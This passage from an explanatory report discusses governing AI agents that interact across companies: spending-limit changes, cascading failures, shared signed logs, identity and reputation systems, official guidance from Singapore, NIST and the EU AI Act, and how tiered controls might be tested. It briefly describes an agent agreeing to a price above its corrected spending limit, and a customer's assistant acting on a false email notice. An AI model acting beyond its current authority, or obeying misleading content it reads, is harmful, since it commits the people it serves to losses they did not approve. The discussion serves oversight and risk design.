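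In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager might simply reverse the purchase, but here the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before the agreement would have prevented the problem, and a cooling-off period would have let the buyer withdraw.

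The companies also need compatible records to investigate a cascade. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system and a log in which each participant signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature shows that the company vouches for its record but does not prove the record is true. Companies may also be reluctant to share prices or customer data, even when that information would explain a failure.

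Open environments lack even a contract, so Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile and either restrict their own agents tightly or join voluntary systems for identity and reputation. Those systems are immature. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each, so favourable reviews from ten agents might all come from one person.

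Nobody has a general way to stop a cascade in an open environment. Stock exchanges can halt trading and software repositories can withdraw a package, but each controls only its own service. Reid and colleagues point out that a halt across many services would need an organisation to coordinate it and legal protection for whoever gives the order. A company's most dependable control is to limit what its own agent can do in an open environment, since it can do that alone.

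Companies may also enter a riskier tier without noticing. The retailer might design its email agent for human readers, but a customer's AI assistant could read the false notice and order a replacement. Reid and colleagues warn against assuming that a system has singular governance just because the company expects to deal with people.

Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents across business functions, and that most public-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits. Companies therefore have a chance to agree on shared controls before such links become common.

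Companies may still do too little to prevent failures if each considers only its own losses. Suppose an extra inspection costs the retailer €10,000 a year and prevents €6,000 of losses for the retailer and €7,000 for the supplier. The inspection is worthwhile for the two companies together but not for the retailer alone. Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion in a model of cyberattacks, where companies underinvest in prevention by more when one company's failure can do more harm to others. The supplier could share the cost, but when the losses fall on many unknown companies, a common rule may be the only practical solution.

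### What official guidance requires

Governments have published more advice about agents than binding rules. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes the January framework as guidance that recommends technical and other measures. The framework's first component is assessing and limiting the risks. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May update added practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, agents from other companies, and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Reid and colleagues cite the January version to support giving agents their own managed identities and tracing where their data came from. Both measures would help reconstruct a cascade.

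The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme on agent standards in February 2026. It covers identity, security and how agents work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes planned sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors, and a separate concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. These steps towards standards do not oblige companies to adopt tiers. American banks have a gap in their guidance, because the model-risk guidance that federal regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, as Hsu and colleagues note.

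The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it has no separate tier for agents. It classes systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they must stay alert to automation bias.

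These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Liu and colleagues criticise the Act for not considering agents, but an agent that scores credit applications would still be high-risk. The larger gap concerns connections between systems, since the retailer's returns agent would probably fall outside the high-risk class, and an agent that supplies false information to a credit-scoring system might too.

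### Does tiering reduce harm?

The evidence so far is indirect. Liu and colleagues demonstrate ARC on an illustrative example, Hsu and colleagues outline a programme for putting their assessments into practice, and Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers. None of them measure whether organisations with tiered controls suffer less harm than similar organisations without them.

In experiments, Waghmare and Sufi's disclosure rule would have required approval for more of the harmful actions than a simpler rule that distinguished reading from writing, which suggests that a good classification can direct attention to the right actions. But putting an agent in a high tier may not make anyone more careful, since developers of safety-critical systems in Wu and colleagues' survey reported being less careful with most approvals.

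Researchers could test this by planting false records in a copy of a company's systems and counting the irreversible effects. They could repeat the test with the same total review time divided evenly, by each agent's own tier, and by effective class. If the argument about paths is correct, dividing it by effective class should prevent more harm than dividing it by each agent's own tier.

Confirming the result in real use would take far more data. Suppose an irreversible loss occurs in one session in 2,000 and better controls halve that rate. Researchers would need about 94,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few retailers could supply that many sessions, but a company that hosts agents for thousands of businesses could.
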